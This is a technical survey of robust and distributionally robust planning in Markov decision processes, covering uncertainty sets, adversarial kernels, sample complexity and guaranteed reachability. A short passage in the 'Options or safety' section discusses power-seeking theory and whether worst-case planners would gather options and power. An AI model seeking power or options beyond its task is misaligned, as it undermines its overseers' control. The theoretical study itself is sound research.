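# Robust and minimax planning over uncertain transition dynamics

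## Planning when the effects of actions are uncertain

Robust planning, a branch of decision theory and operations research, deals with choosing a sequence of actions when the planner does not know exactly how those actions change the world. A robust planner considers a set of possible models, scores each course of action by its worst result under any of those models, and picks the course whose worst result is best. Researchers have applied it to problems such as routing aircraft and moving a robot's controller from a simulator to the real machine.

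### Markov decision processes

Most of this work builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice developed in operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s. An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel, which is a table of the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

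For example, suppose a factory machine is either running or broken. Each day that it runs, the operator chooses between running it fast, which earns 1, and running it slowly, which earns 0.8. Running it fast breaks it with probability p each day, while running it slowly never does. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always fast" or "always slow". In general, a policy can depend on the whole history so far and can choose actions at random. The planner compares policies by a single number, usually the expected discounted reward, in which a reward that arrives t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the process ends. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 every day forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

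The value function of a policy gives its expected discounted reward from each starting state. Starting from a running machine, "always slow" has value 80. The value v of "always fast" satisfies v = 1 + 0.99(1 − p)v, because the operator earns 1 today and is in the same position tomorrow if the machine survives. Solving for v gives v = 1/(0.01 + 0.99p).

The best attainable value obeys the Bellman equation:

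v(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here P is the transition kernel, r the reward, and the sum runs over next states s′. The value of a state is the best action's immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, where "best" means the action that maximises this total. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the standard results for finite MDPs that the equation has exactly one solution and that a policy taking a maximising action in every state is optimal from all starting points, without memory or randomness. The solution is also easy to find in principle, by applying the right-hand side repeatedly from any initial guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

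### Known odds, odds over models, and no odds

All of this assumes that the transition kernel is known. The operator still cannot predict which day a fast-running machine will break, but knows the odds and can account for them by taking an expectation.

Suppose instead that the operator doesn't know p. The logbook shows 150 days of fast running with no breakdowns, so the nominal kernel, the planner's best single estimate, has p = 0. But a machine that breaks down on 2% of fast days would still have about a one in twenty chance of running for 150 such days without a breakdown.

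A Bayesian planner puts a probability distribution over kernels, updates it on the logbook, and averages each policy's value over the result. The choice of policy can then depend on the starting distribution, or prior. If the operator starts by treating every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, "always fast" is worth about 68 after the 150 clean days, and running slow is better. The Jeffreys prior, another textbook choice for someone who knows little, puts more weight near 0 and 1. It makes "always fast" worth about 81, so running fast is better. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, object that the Bayesian approach requires a complete prior over the transition matrix, which few people could supply for a problem with many states.

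The remaining option is to say only that p lies between 0 and 0.02, without assigning probabilities to the values in that range. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) follows the decision-analysis convention of calling this ambiguity and reserving "uncertainty" for random quantities with known probabilities. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty. The terminology is a little confusing, because the standard name for a set of kernels with no probabilities assigned to them is "uncertainty set", even though the set expresses ambiguity.

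### The robust objective and its adversary

Write 𝒫 for the uncertainty set and R(π, P) for the expected discounted reward of policy π when the kernel is P. The robust planner solves

max over policies π of min over kernels P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy. If p for the machine can be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, "always fast" has a robust value of 1/(0.01 + 0.0198), or about 34, while "always slow" still has 80, so the robust planner runs the machine slowly.

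Grand-Clément treats data as the natural source of the uncertainty set. Each estimated transition probability gets an interval, wider where there are fewer observations, and the set contains every kernel that fits inside these intervals. Choosing the width requires judgement, as choosing a prior does, but the choice matters little in this example. Fast running becomes the worse choice once p exceeds about 0.25%, and any confidence level above roughly one third gives an interval that extends that far.

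The formula is often described as a game between the planner and an adversary, sometimes called Nature. The planner announces a policy, and the adversary then picks the kernel in 𝒫 under which that policy performs worst. In the basic version, the policy can react to events as they unfold, but the adversary must choose one kernel at the start and keep it.

The adversary is a device for calculating a policy's robust value. If the true kernel lies in 𝒫, the policy's expected return is at least that value, whether or not the environment is actually adversarial. If 𝒫 is a 95% confidence region, this guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

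A second example shows why the adversary should not be read as a belief about the transition probability. Grand-Clément uses a small MDP in which a fork leads to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0, and then back to the fork. One action reaches the good state with probability p, the other with probability 1 − p. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the worst case is p = 0.3 for the first action and p = 0.8 for the second. The planner therefore scores the two actions against different kernels, and no single estimate of p produces both scores. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin gives a one-half chance of reaching the good state whatever p is, which is better than the worst case of either action alone.

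Still, a policy chosen for the worst case gives up reward when the true dynamics are more favorable. If the machine never breaks, running it slowly earns a fifth less than it could have earned. Iyengar warns that the adversarial model is not always appropriate. His concern is rectangularity, the condition that the adversary's choice at one state does not restrict its choice at another. His robust version of the Bellman equation requires this condition.

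### What an ordinary policy can lose

The usual argument for robust planning is that ordinary optimal policies are sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui's early conference paper stated that optimal solutions are very sensitive to these probabilities. The journal version, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), softens this to "may be very sensitive", which is more accurate, as the machine example shows. The table gives the value of each policy, starting from a running machine, for three discount factors.

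| Discount factor γ | Always fast, if p = 0 | Always fast, if p = 0.02 | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 33.6 | 80 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 47.7 | 800 |

With γ = 0.9, the error of two percentage points does no harm, since fast running is still the better policy at p = 0.02 and a robust planner would choose it too. With γ = 0.99, the same error reduces the ordinary planner's expected value by two thirds, and slow running would have earned more than twice as much. With γ = 0.999, the ordinary policy collects about a twentieth of the value calculated from the nominal kernel. A small daily risk of an irreversible loss matters far more to someone who looks a thousand days ahead than to someone who looks ten days ahead. At p = 0.02, "always fast" is worth at most 50 for any γ, while the value of "always slow" grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the gap between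 them grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that in some robust MDPs the worst-case value of the nominally optimal policy falls short of the best robust value by at least c/(1 − γ), where c is a positive constant and γ is the discount factor. When rewards are at most 1 in size, no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall cannot be of a larger order. They conclude that, in that sense, the worst case of a non-robust policy can be as bad as that of an arbitrary one.

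The proof uses two states, 0 and 1, and two kernels. Under the nominal kernel, the agent loses a little over one unit of reward (100γ/99) when it moves from state 0 to state 1, then collects 1 per step there forever. Under the other kernel, the action that collects the reward also returns the agent to state 0, where it must take the same loss to get back to state 1. The nominally optimal policy repeats this loop forever at a small net loss. The robust policy stays in state 0 and collects no reward.

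This supports little beyond the order of growth. The constant in the proof is γ/198, and at γ = 0.99 the shortfall is only about half a unit in a problem where the value predicted under the nominal kernel is 98. The two kernels also give opposite outcomes for one transition, each with certainty, and nobody would make that error when estimating from even a modest sample. The machine example is better evidence on both counts, since its error is small enough for 150 days of data to miss and the resulting loss is a large share of the total.

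Panaganti and Kalathil also tested a more ordinary kind of error, using a game in which a gambler bets on coin flips until she reaches $100 or goes broke. They computed one policy for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and other policies that guard against a set of kernels around that estimate, then played 1,000 games at each of several true probabilities. As the true probability of heads fell below 0.6, the first policy's win rate dropped sharply, and the robust policies did consistently better.

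### From Wald to robust MDPs

The rule of judging an option by its worst outcome is much older than robust MDPs. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced it to statistics in 1939 as the principle of minimising the maximum risk. According to a biography at the University of St Andrews, his work culminated in his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, and opinions differ on how much the principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. The rule is called minimax when outcomes are expressed as losses and maximin when they are expressed as gains. Wald recommended it cautiously, as a reasonable solution when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

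That left open why a rational person should follow the rule. Economists approached the question through observed behaviour, particularly an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and a second holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. People typically do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn fits these choices, because black and red would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one.

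Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, explained the pattern by supposing that people hold a set of priors and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. They then derived the rule from axioms on preference. Most of the axioms are standard, but the independence axiom is weaker than usual. The usual form requires that if a person prefers f to g, the preference survives mixing both with any third option h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is a constant, meaning that it yields the same thing in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two options is at least as good as either if the person is indifferent between them. Together, these axioms allow a person to prefer tossing a coin to choose between black and red in Ellsberg's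 second urn over betting on either color directly. The toss gives exactly an even chance of winning, so it removes the ambiguity that each bet has alone. The coin toss at the fork works for the same reason.

The axioms all hold exactly when the person maximises the minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The preferences determine that set uniquely unless the person is indifferent between all options. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their axioms imply Wald's criterion if the set is interpreted as the possible distributions in a statistical problem. However, the result concerns a single choice and does not cover how the set should behave as a decision unfolds over time. The set also describes a person's preferences, whereas an engineer would want to build it from data.

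Operations researchers had been working on the sequential problem separately. Iyengar traces this work to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who let the transition probabilities range over a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. He complains that neither they nor their successors explained how to construct the polytope, and that their methods required at least ten times as much computation as ordinary planning. The two papers that established the modern subject, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui, appeared in 2005 after circulating for some years. Iyengar credited the economists and took rectangularity from Epstein and Schneider's work on multiple priors over time. Nilim and El Ghaoui started from an aircraft routing problem. Both papers built uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that planning against such sets takes only modestly more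 computation than ordinary planning.

### Options or safety

We can know how to compute a robust policy without knowing what kind of states it will lead to. In the machine example, the robust planner runs the machine slowly. This safe choice also keeps options open, because the machine remains available for either speed tomorrow.

Suppose slow running also carries a daily breakdown risk somewhere between 0 and 1%, and the operator can permanently seal the machine so that it earns 0.5 a day forever. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case value is now about 40 for slow running and about 34 for fast running, while sealing guarantees 50. The robust planner therefore seals the machine on the first day, giving up every later choice. A planner who relied on a record of no breakdowns would have kept it running.

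However, an agent that does not know which route will fail has a reason to keep several open. Much of the theory of power-seeking in artificial agents starts from the observation that ordinary planners tend to favour states from which they can reach many others. Alexander Turner and co-authors proposed a measure called POWER, which scores a state by the best value attainable from it, averaged over many possible goals. But a worst-case planner values an option only if it will still work when the dynamics turn out badly. Planning for the worst could therefore lead an agent either to gather options, and the power that comes with them, or to settle into a few states where little can go wrong.

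## Distributionally robust reinforcement learning

An interval on the machine's breakdown probability is one way to build an uncertainty set. Research on learning robust policies mostly uses a ball instead, which contains every kernel within a chosen distance of the nominal kernel. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from observed transitions and rewards. The learning is distributionally robust when the agent maximises its worst result over such a ball. The choice of distance affects which actions the agent prefers and how much data it needs.

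### From recorded transitions to a ball

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. For each state and action, the learner samples N next states and uses the observed frequencies as the nominal probabilities. It then chooses a distance between probability distributions and a radius, and allows every next-state distribution within that radius of the nominal one. Because it does this separately for each state and action, the uncertainty set is rectangular and the robust Bellman equation applies. This equation replaces the ordinary expectation with the worst-case expectation, which is the lowest expected value under any allowed distribution.

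The radius can also be a modelling choice that protects against differences between training and deployment. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats it this way and bounds the sampling error separately. If a simulator misdescribes a robot, a confidence region around the simulator's kernel may shrink with more simulated data until it excludes the real robot's kernel. A learner that also has a few samples from the target environment can move the centre of the ball. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) centres it on an estimate that combines those samples with side information about how the two environments are related.

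Using one radius everywhere can discard what the planner knows about particular actions. After 150 days without a breakdown, the nominal kernel gives the machine a survival probability of 1 at either speed. Balls of equal radius then give both speeds the same worst-case probability of a breakdown, and the planner runs the machine fast because that earns more. Under the interval model, the planner ran it slowly because the model treated slow running as known to be safe and fast running as uncertain. To reach the same decision with balls, the planner would need a smaller radius for slow running.

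### A second meaning of the term

Grand-Clément uses "distributionally robust MDP" for a different model, in which the transition kernel is random and the adversary picks its distribution from a given set. He assumes that the kernel is redrawn each period, independently across states, and that the planner never observes the draw, so only the average kernel matters. If the possible averages form a closed, convex set, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with that set as its uncertainty set, and the set is rectangular across states.

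The reduction depends on nature redrawing the kernel at every step. Suppose that p, the daily breakdown probability under fast running, is 0 or 0.02 with equal chance. If nature redraws p every day, the machine behaves as if p were 0.01, and "always fast" is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99. If nature draws p once and keeps it, "always fast" is worth about 67, the average of 100 and 33.6. Each day without a breakdown is then evidence that p is 0, so a good policy may depend on the history. Grand-Clément notes that such problems are intractable in general, even with two candidate kernels. The rest of this section uses the more common meaning of "distributionally robust", which involves a ball around one nominal kernel.

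### What the adversary can do inside each ball

The table covers four common balls. P is the nominal distribution over next states for a given state and action, V is the value of each next state, and min V is the lowest value of any state in the problem. Huang and colleagues give the last three formulas.

| Ball | Distributions it contains | Worst-case expectation of V |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, size R | (1 − R)P + Rq, for any distribution q | (1 − R) E_P[V] + R min V |
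| Total variation, radius ρ | All that result from moving at most ρ of the probability in P | max over τ of E_P[min(V, τ)] − ρ(τ − min V) |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL), radius δ | All q with Σ q log(q/P) ≤ δ | max over λ ≥ 0 of −λ log E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ |
| Wasserstein, radius ρ | All that result from moving probability in P at a total cost of at most ρ, where cost is probability times distance | max over η ≥ 0 of E_P[min over y of (V(y) + η d(s′, y))] − ηρ |

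The last three formulas are duals. The adversary's problem is to choose a distribution with one entry for every state. The dual gives the same answer by searching over a single number, which makes each step of robust planning computationally practical.

In the KL case, each successor's worst-case probability is proportional to its nominal probability times exp(−V/λ). This shifts probability toward low-value successors, more strongly when λ is small. Successors with nominal probability zero stay at zero, so an adversary restricted to a KL ball can only reweight successors that the nominal kernel already allows and cannot alter a deterministic transition.

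This makes the KL ball very sensitive to whether a failure has zero probability or a tiny one under the nominal kernel. With radius 0.1, the adversary can raise a one-in-a-million failure probability to about 1.2%, but it can't raise a probability of zero. The worst-case breakdown probability is 0 if the machine's logbook shows no breakdowns in 150 fast days, but about 7% a day if it shows one.

Under total variation, by contrast, the adversary can move up to ρ of the probability from the best successors to the worst state in the whole problem, even if the nominal kernel never leads there. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that earlier work on these balls formally admitted only distributions that put all their probability on the nominal successors. They drop this restriction and prove that the dual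 formula still holds. With the restriction, the adversary could not change deterministic transitions here either.

In the contamination model, with probability R, the adversary chooses the next state freely. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this model for systems that face random perturbations, attacks or outliers in the data. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the usual version does not reflect realistic discrepancies, and proposes one limited to neighbouring states.

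A Wasserstein ball requires a distance between states, such as physical distance for a robot. The adversary can then move a lot of probability a short way or a little probability a long way. If a robot's nominal destination lies 0.1 units from a state worth 0, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary send it to that state half the time. If the nearest bad state is 1 unit away, the same radius lets the adversary move only 5% of the probability there. Planning against this ball therefore penalises routes that pass close to danger, even if the robot never slips under the nominal kernel.

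### A gamble against a sure thing

Suppose an agent must choose between a gamble and a sure move to a state worth 0.35. The gamble has a 50% chance of leading to a state worth 1 and a 50% chance of leading to a state worth 0. An ordinary planner takes the gamble because it is worth 0.5 on average.

With a KL ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can cut the chance of the good state from 0.5 to about 0.28. (The maximising λ in the dual formula is about 1.06.) The gamble is then worth about 0.28, while the sure move is still worth 0.35 because it has only one possible successor. The robust planner therefore chooses the sure move, and would do so at any radius above about 0.046.

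With a total-variation ball of radius 0.22 and a worst state worth 0, the gamble is again worth 0.28. However, the adversary can now also divert 22% of the sure move's probability to the worst state. This reduces the move's value to 0.78 × 0.35, or about 0.27, so the planner takes the gamble.

| Action | Nominal | KL, radius 0.1 | Total variation, radius 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
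| Sure move | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The two balls penalise the gamble equally, so the difference comes entirely from how they treat the sure move. Under total variation the gamble's margin is small, and the planner would switch to the sure move at a radius above about 0.23. The margin does not depend on the worst state's value, because the planner in effect discards the best 22% of each action's outcomes and compares the rest. If the worst state were worth −10, both actions would lose a further 2.2 and the gamble would stay slightly ahead.

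Under contamination, the term R min V is the same for every action, so it can't affect their ranking. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) makes the related point that this penalty does not depend on the policy. The best policy under contamination is therefore the best policy for the nominal kernel with the discount factor cut from γ to γ(1 − R), which gives future rewards less weight.

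That can make a planner less careful. Suppose the nominal breakdown probability is 2% under fast running and zero under slow running. At γ = 0.99, an ordinary planner runs the machine slowly, because slow running has a value of 80 and fast running 33.6. Contamination with R = 0.1 reduces the effective discount factor to 0.891, and fast running becomes the better choice, with a value of 7.9 against 7.3 for slow running. The adversary can break the machine one day in ten at either speed, so running it slowly gives little protection. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 gives the same ranking for the same reason. Under a KL ball, slow running keeps its value of 80 and the value of fast running can only fall, so the planner still runs the machine slowly.

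The choice of uncertainty set affects whether robust agents gather options or settle somewhere safe. A KL ball favors policies with predictable transitions, while contamination mainly shortens the planning horizon. An argument that robust agents prefer safe states therefore needs to specify which set it assumes.

### Robust Q-learning and the trouble with one sample

Q-learning is a standard method for learning a policy without first estimating the kernel. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each observed transition to a next state s′, it moves Q(s, a) a small step toward a target:

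r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

One observed next state is enough because, for fixed estimates, the target is right on average. Individual samples are noisy, but the noise cancels over many updates.

The contamination ball preserves this property. The robust target replaces the value of the next state with (1 − R) times that value plus R times the lowest value of any state. The average of this target is exactly the worst-case expectation. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) uses this to build a robust Q-learning algorithm that needs only the current sample, and proves that it converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor.

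For the other balls, the worst-case expectation is a nonlinear function of the nominal distribution, so averaging over samples gives the wrong answer. In the same gamble with a KL ball of radius 0.1, the correct worst-case value is 0.28. A learner that sees a single outcome has an estimated distribution with only one successor, which the KL adversary cannot change. Its robust estimate is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so it averages 0.5, the value with no robustness. With two samples per update, the estimate is 1 a quarter of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 0.28 otherwise, which averages 0.39. Using more samples in each update removes this error, but running more updates does not.

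Researchers have mostly handled the bias by sampling many next states per update. Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* that existing methods typically need at least on the order of 1/ε samples per update, where ε is the target accuracy. One alternative draws a random number of samples with a bounded average. Others use only one sample per update, but either converge more slowly or have no proven convergence rate.

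Wang and Zhang avoid the exact robust problem. For a small KL radius, the worst-case expectation is approximately

mean − √(2δ) × standard deviation

where both quantities refer to the value of the next state under the nominal kernel. For the gamble this gives 0.276, close to the exact 0.280. A single sample gives unbiased estimates of the mean and of the mean square. The algorithm therefore keeps running averages of both, computes the standard deviation from them, and updates the values on a slower schedule. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n updates, the usual rate for an average.

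The method has two limitations. Each update needs a next-state sample for every state and action, so the learner needs a simulator that it can query anywhere. The convergence proof also requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) to be below 1. At γ = 0.99 this limits the radius to about 0.00005, far below the 0.1 used in the gamble. Wang and Zhang say that the condition reflects a worst-case analysis and that their results often hold at much larger radii, and they give an experiment as an example.

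### Robust policy gradients

Policy gradient methods give the policy adjustable parameters, estimate how its value changes with each one, and adjust them in small steps to increase that value. They are the usual choice when there are too many states or actions to tabulate. In the robust version, changing the policy can also change the worst-case transition kernel. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) say in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* that this is why the standard argument does not apply directly.

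The worst-case value can lack a gradient at the best policy, as it does in the fork from the opening section. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, the worst-case p is 0.3 when x is above 0.5 and 0.8 when x is below it. The worst-case value therefore rises toward the best policy, x = 0.5, from both sides and has a kink there.

Hafsi and colleagues handle Wasserstein balls by computing directional derivatives of the robust objective. If several kernels tie for worst, the derivative depends on the direction and comes from a minimum or maximum over those kernels. If a single kernel is worst and some stability conditions hold, the robust gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient with that kernel held fixed. This result supports a simpler method, used by other researchers, that alternates between finding an approximately worst kernel and taking an ordinary gradient step under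 it. Contamination sets are even easier to handle because their worst case has an explicit formula.

Huang and colleagues extend robust learning to continuous states and actions for every ball in the table except contamination, and for the chi-square ball discussed below. They fit a generative model to a fixed set of recorded transitions, use the dual formulas to estimate the robust value of the current policy, and then improve the policy. Their error bounds have separate terms for the fitted model, the value estimate, and the bias from plugging an estimated distribution into a nonlinear formula. The bounds assume that the data cover the relevant states and actions.

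### How much data robustness costs

Most theory on data requirements assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner asks about. The sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best robust value. For an ordinary MDP with S states and A actions, it is of order

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

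up to logarithmic factors. The next table gives the current bounds as multiples of this amount. The KL figures come from Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, and the others from Chen and colleagues. The chi-square ball contains distributions for which the sum of (q − P)²/P is at most the radius. Like the KL ball, it only reweights existing successors. In the KL row, p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel.

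| Ball, with radius σ | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | (1 − γ)/max(1 − γ, σ) | Same |
| Chi-square | 1 + σ/(1 − γ) | 1 + max(√σ, σ)/(1 − γ) |
| KL, for σ from 1 − γ up to 1 and below log(1/p_min) | max(1, σe^σ/(1 − γ), σ²(1 − γ)/p_min) | 1 + min(e^(σ/p_min), √σ/p_min, 1/p_min) + √σ/(1 − γ) |

We can compare the balls by choosing radii that each reduce the gamble's value to 0.28: 0.22 for total variation, about 0.19 for chi-square and 0.1 for KL. With γ = 0.99, total variation needs about a twentieth as much data as an ordinary MDP. Chi-square needs 20 to 45 times as much as an ordinary MDP, and KL needs 11 to 33 times as much if no nominal probability is below one half. These ratios are only orders of magnitude because the bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

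A robust policy can be easier to learn than an ordinary one. Under total variation, the adversary can send the agent to the worst state from anywhere, so the advantage of being in a good state doesn't last long. Lu and colleagues prove that in finite-horizon problems with rewards between 0 and 1, the best and worst states differ in value by at most 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.22, that is about 4.5, however long the horizon. Estimation errors then matter less because the value depends less on which state comes next. The same limit reduces how much an agent can gain by reaching a well-connected state.

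Chen and colleagues explain that chi-square balls require more samples because the shape of each ball depends strongly on the nominal distribution at its centre. A small error in that distribution can produce a much larger error in the worst-case expectation.

For KL, the sample requirement remains uncertain when some transitions are rare. If the smallest nominal probability is 0.001 instead of one half, the upper bound in the example rises to about 350 times the ordinary requirement, while the lower bound stays at 11 times. But once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can force the worst successor that the nominal kernel allows. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent then only needs to plan for the worst possible path, and that about SA/p_min samples are necessary and sufficient. This number does not depend on the accuracy ε because the learner only needs to discover which successors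 are possible, not how likely they are.

For contamination, Wang and colleagues cite an upper bound of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) samples. At γ = 0.99, this is 10,000 times the requirement for ordinary MDPs. The bound is probably far too pessimistic. Contamination amounts to ordinary planning with a smaller discount factor, so the known bound for ordinary MDPs implies a requirement of the same order as for total variation.

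### States that training never visits

A generative model lets the learner sample transitions from any state, but an online agent must first reach a state to learn about it, and it can act only in the nominal environment. The adversary may send the agent to states that it would never reach in that environment.

Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift, and prove that it makes efficient learning impossible in general under total variation. They measure performance by regret, the total shortfall in robust value over K episodes of H steps each. In an ordinary MDP, good algorithms have regret that grows roughly as √K, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. They construct robust problems in which every algorithm has regret of order at least ρHK on some instance, so the average shortfall doesn't go to zero. Extra exploration doesn't help if the learner can't reach the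 states that matter. An earlier paper by Dong and colleagues claimed √K regret for a closely related problem, but Lu and colleagues found essential errors in its proofs, as did He, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*.

Learning becomes possible under total variation if rewards cannot be negative and the problem contains a state whose best robust value is zero, such as the broken machine. The adversary then does the most damage by sending the agent to that state, where the agent has nothing to learn because no action does better than any other. Under this condition, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that has regret of order √K and needs about min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. The condition seems reasonable when the main danger is an irrecoverable failure,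 but less so when a change in the environment might leave the agent in an unfamiliar state from which it could still recover by choosing well.

KL balls have the same difficulty, even though they never add new successors. An agent can learn little about a state it reaches only once in a million episodes, and the KL adversary can make such a state common. The zero-value state does not help much either. Under total variation, the adversary moves all the diverted probability to the worst state, so every state with something to learn becomes less likely than in training. The KL adversary shifts probability toward all the poor successors, including some where the agent's choice matters.

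He and colleagues measure the difficulty with a ratio. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in the state under the worst-case kernel by the probability under the nominal kernel, and they call the largest result C. In an ordinary MDP, C is 1. The one-in-a-million failure that a KL ball raises to 1.2% gives a ratio of about 12,000. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, and its regret grows as √(CK) for total-variation, KL and chi-square balls. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on C and K in general. They also construct problems in which C grows exponentially with the number of actions, so learning takes exponentially many episodes.

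*ORVIT* (2025) also studies online learning for a general class of balls that includes these three. It notes that earlier algorithms assumed access to an exploratory policy, one that already visits the environment thoroughly. He and colleagues show that even thorough exploration is not enough when the nominal environment does not lead the agent to all the states it needs to learn about. The agent then needs data from another source, such as a simulator that can start in those states.

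## Successors the agent can choose and successors it cannot

An agent can reach a state because it chose to or because the environment sent it there. A diagram of an MDP shows both cases as arrows between states, so counting arrows does not distinguish them. For a robust planner, an extra arrow can only help if the agent controls it and can only hurt if the adversary does.

"Many reachable successors" can therefore mean many possible successors or many states with guaranteed reachability. A state is a possible successor if it may follow, whether or not the agent can bring it about. A state has guaranteed reachability if the agent can bring it about whatever the adversary does.

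### A hub and a narrow branch

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. One leads to a single end state, and the other leads to a hub with k exits, each to its own end state. Every route takes the same number of steps, and the agent receives the reward of the end state it reaches. The k + 1 rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and the agent knows them before it moves.

If the agent also knows the dynamics, the hub's value is the largest of its k rewards. Each of the k + 1 rewards is equally likely to be the largest overall, so the hub is the better branch for k/(k + 1) of reward draws, or three quarters when k = 3. The average best reward is also k/(k + 1) at the hub, compared with one half on the narrow branch. POWER measures averages of this kind.

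### Computing what the agent can guarantee

Computer scientists treat guaranteed reachability as a game on a graph, where each state belongs to one of two players, who chooses the next move there. Robust MDPs fit this form if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, meaning rectangular across state-action pairs and not only across states. Grand-Clément splits each step in two. The agent picks an action a at state s, which leads to an intermediate state (s, a), where the adversary picks the distribution of the next state. For pure reachability questions, the adversary can pick the next state directly from the possible successors.

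*A Zone-Based Algorithm for Timed Parity Games* (2025) defines the attractor of a target set T as all the states from which a player has a strategy that guarantees reaching T. The calculation works backwards from the target:

A₀ = T

Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ together with every state s that has some action a such that all possible successors of (s, a) lie in Aᵢ

The sets only grow, so they stop changing after at most as many rounds as there are states, as *Games on Graphs* (2024) notes. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives a running time proportional to the number of edges. In any state outside the final set, every action has at least one possible successor that is also outside. The adversary can pick that successor every time and keep the agent away from the target forever. So from every state, either the agent can force a visit to the target or the adversary can prevent one.

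Researchers in automated planning use the same calculation for actions with several possible outcomes. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes weak plans, which have some chance of reaching the goal, from strong plans, which are guaranteed to reach it. Replacing "all possible successors" with "some possible successor" in the rule above gives the states that have a weak plan. To find a strong plan, *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2013) labels each state with the round in which it entered the set. In each state, the plan then takes an action whose outcomes all have lower labels, so every outcome brings the agent closer to the goal.

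If the target is the end state behind exit 1 and every exit works as expected, the hub enters the set in round 1 and the starting state enters in round 2. The same holds when the target is the end state behind any other exit. If the adversary can divert the agent from any exit to a worthless state, exit 1 has two possible successors, one of them outside the target, so the hub never enters the set. The hub now has k + 1 possible successors instead of k, but the agent can no longer guarantee reaching any particular end state.

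The attractor does not depend on probabilities, so the result would be the same if the adversary could divert the agent only once in a million attempts. That is too strict for many purposes, particularly if the agent can try again after a failure. Cimatti and colleagues' strong cyclic plans allow for this. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* defines them as plans under which every fair execution reaches the goal, where "fair" means that the execution does not stay in a loop forever if some outcome leads out of it. If a diverted agent could return to the hub, and each attempt succeeded with at least some fixed positive probability, the agent would eventually reach its chosen end state with probability 1. But it might never get there if the uncertainty set contained a kernel under which the diversion always happened.

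### Two monotonicity facts

Robust values do take probabilities into account. For an sa-rectangular set, the best robust value v* solves the robust Bellman equation v = Tv, where

Tv(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

𝒫(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that the adversary may choose after action a in state s. Grand-Clément proves that T is monotone, meaning that if v ≤ w in every state, then Tv ≤ Tw. Applying T repeatedly to any initial guess produces values that converge to v*, as with the ordinary Bellman equation.

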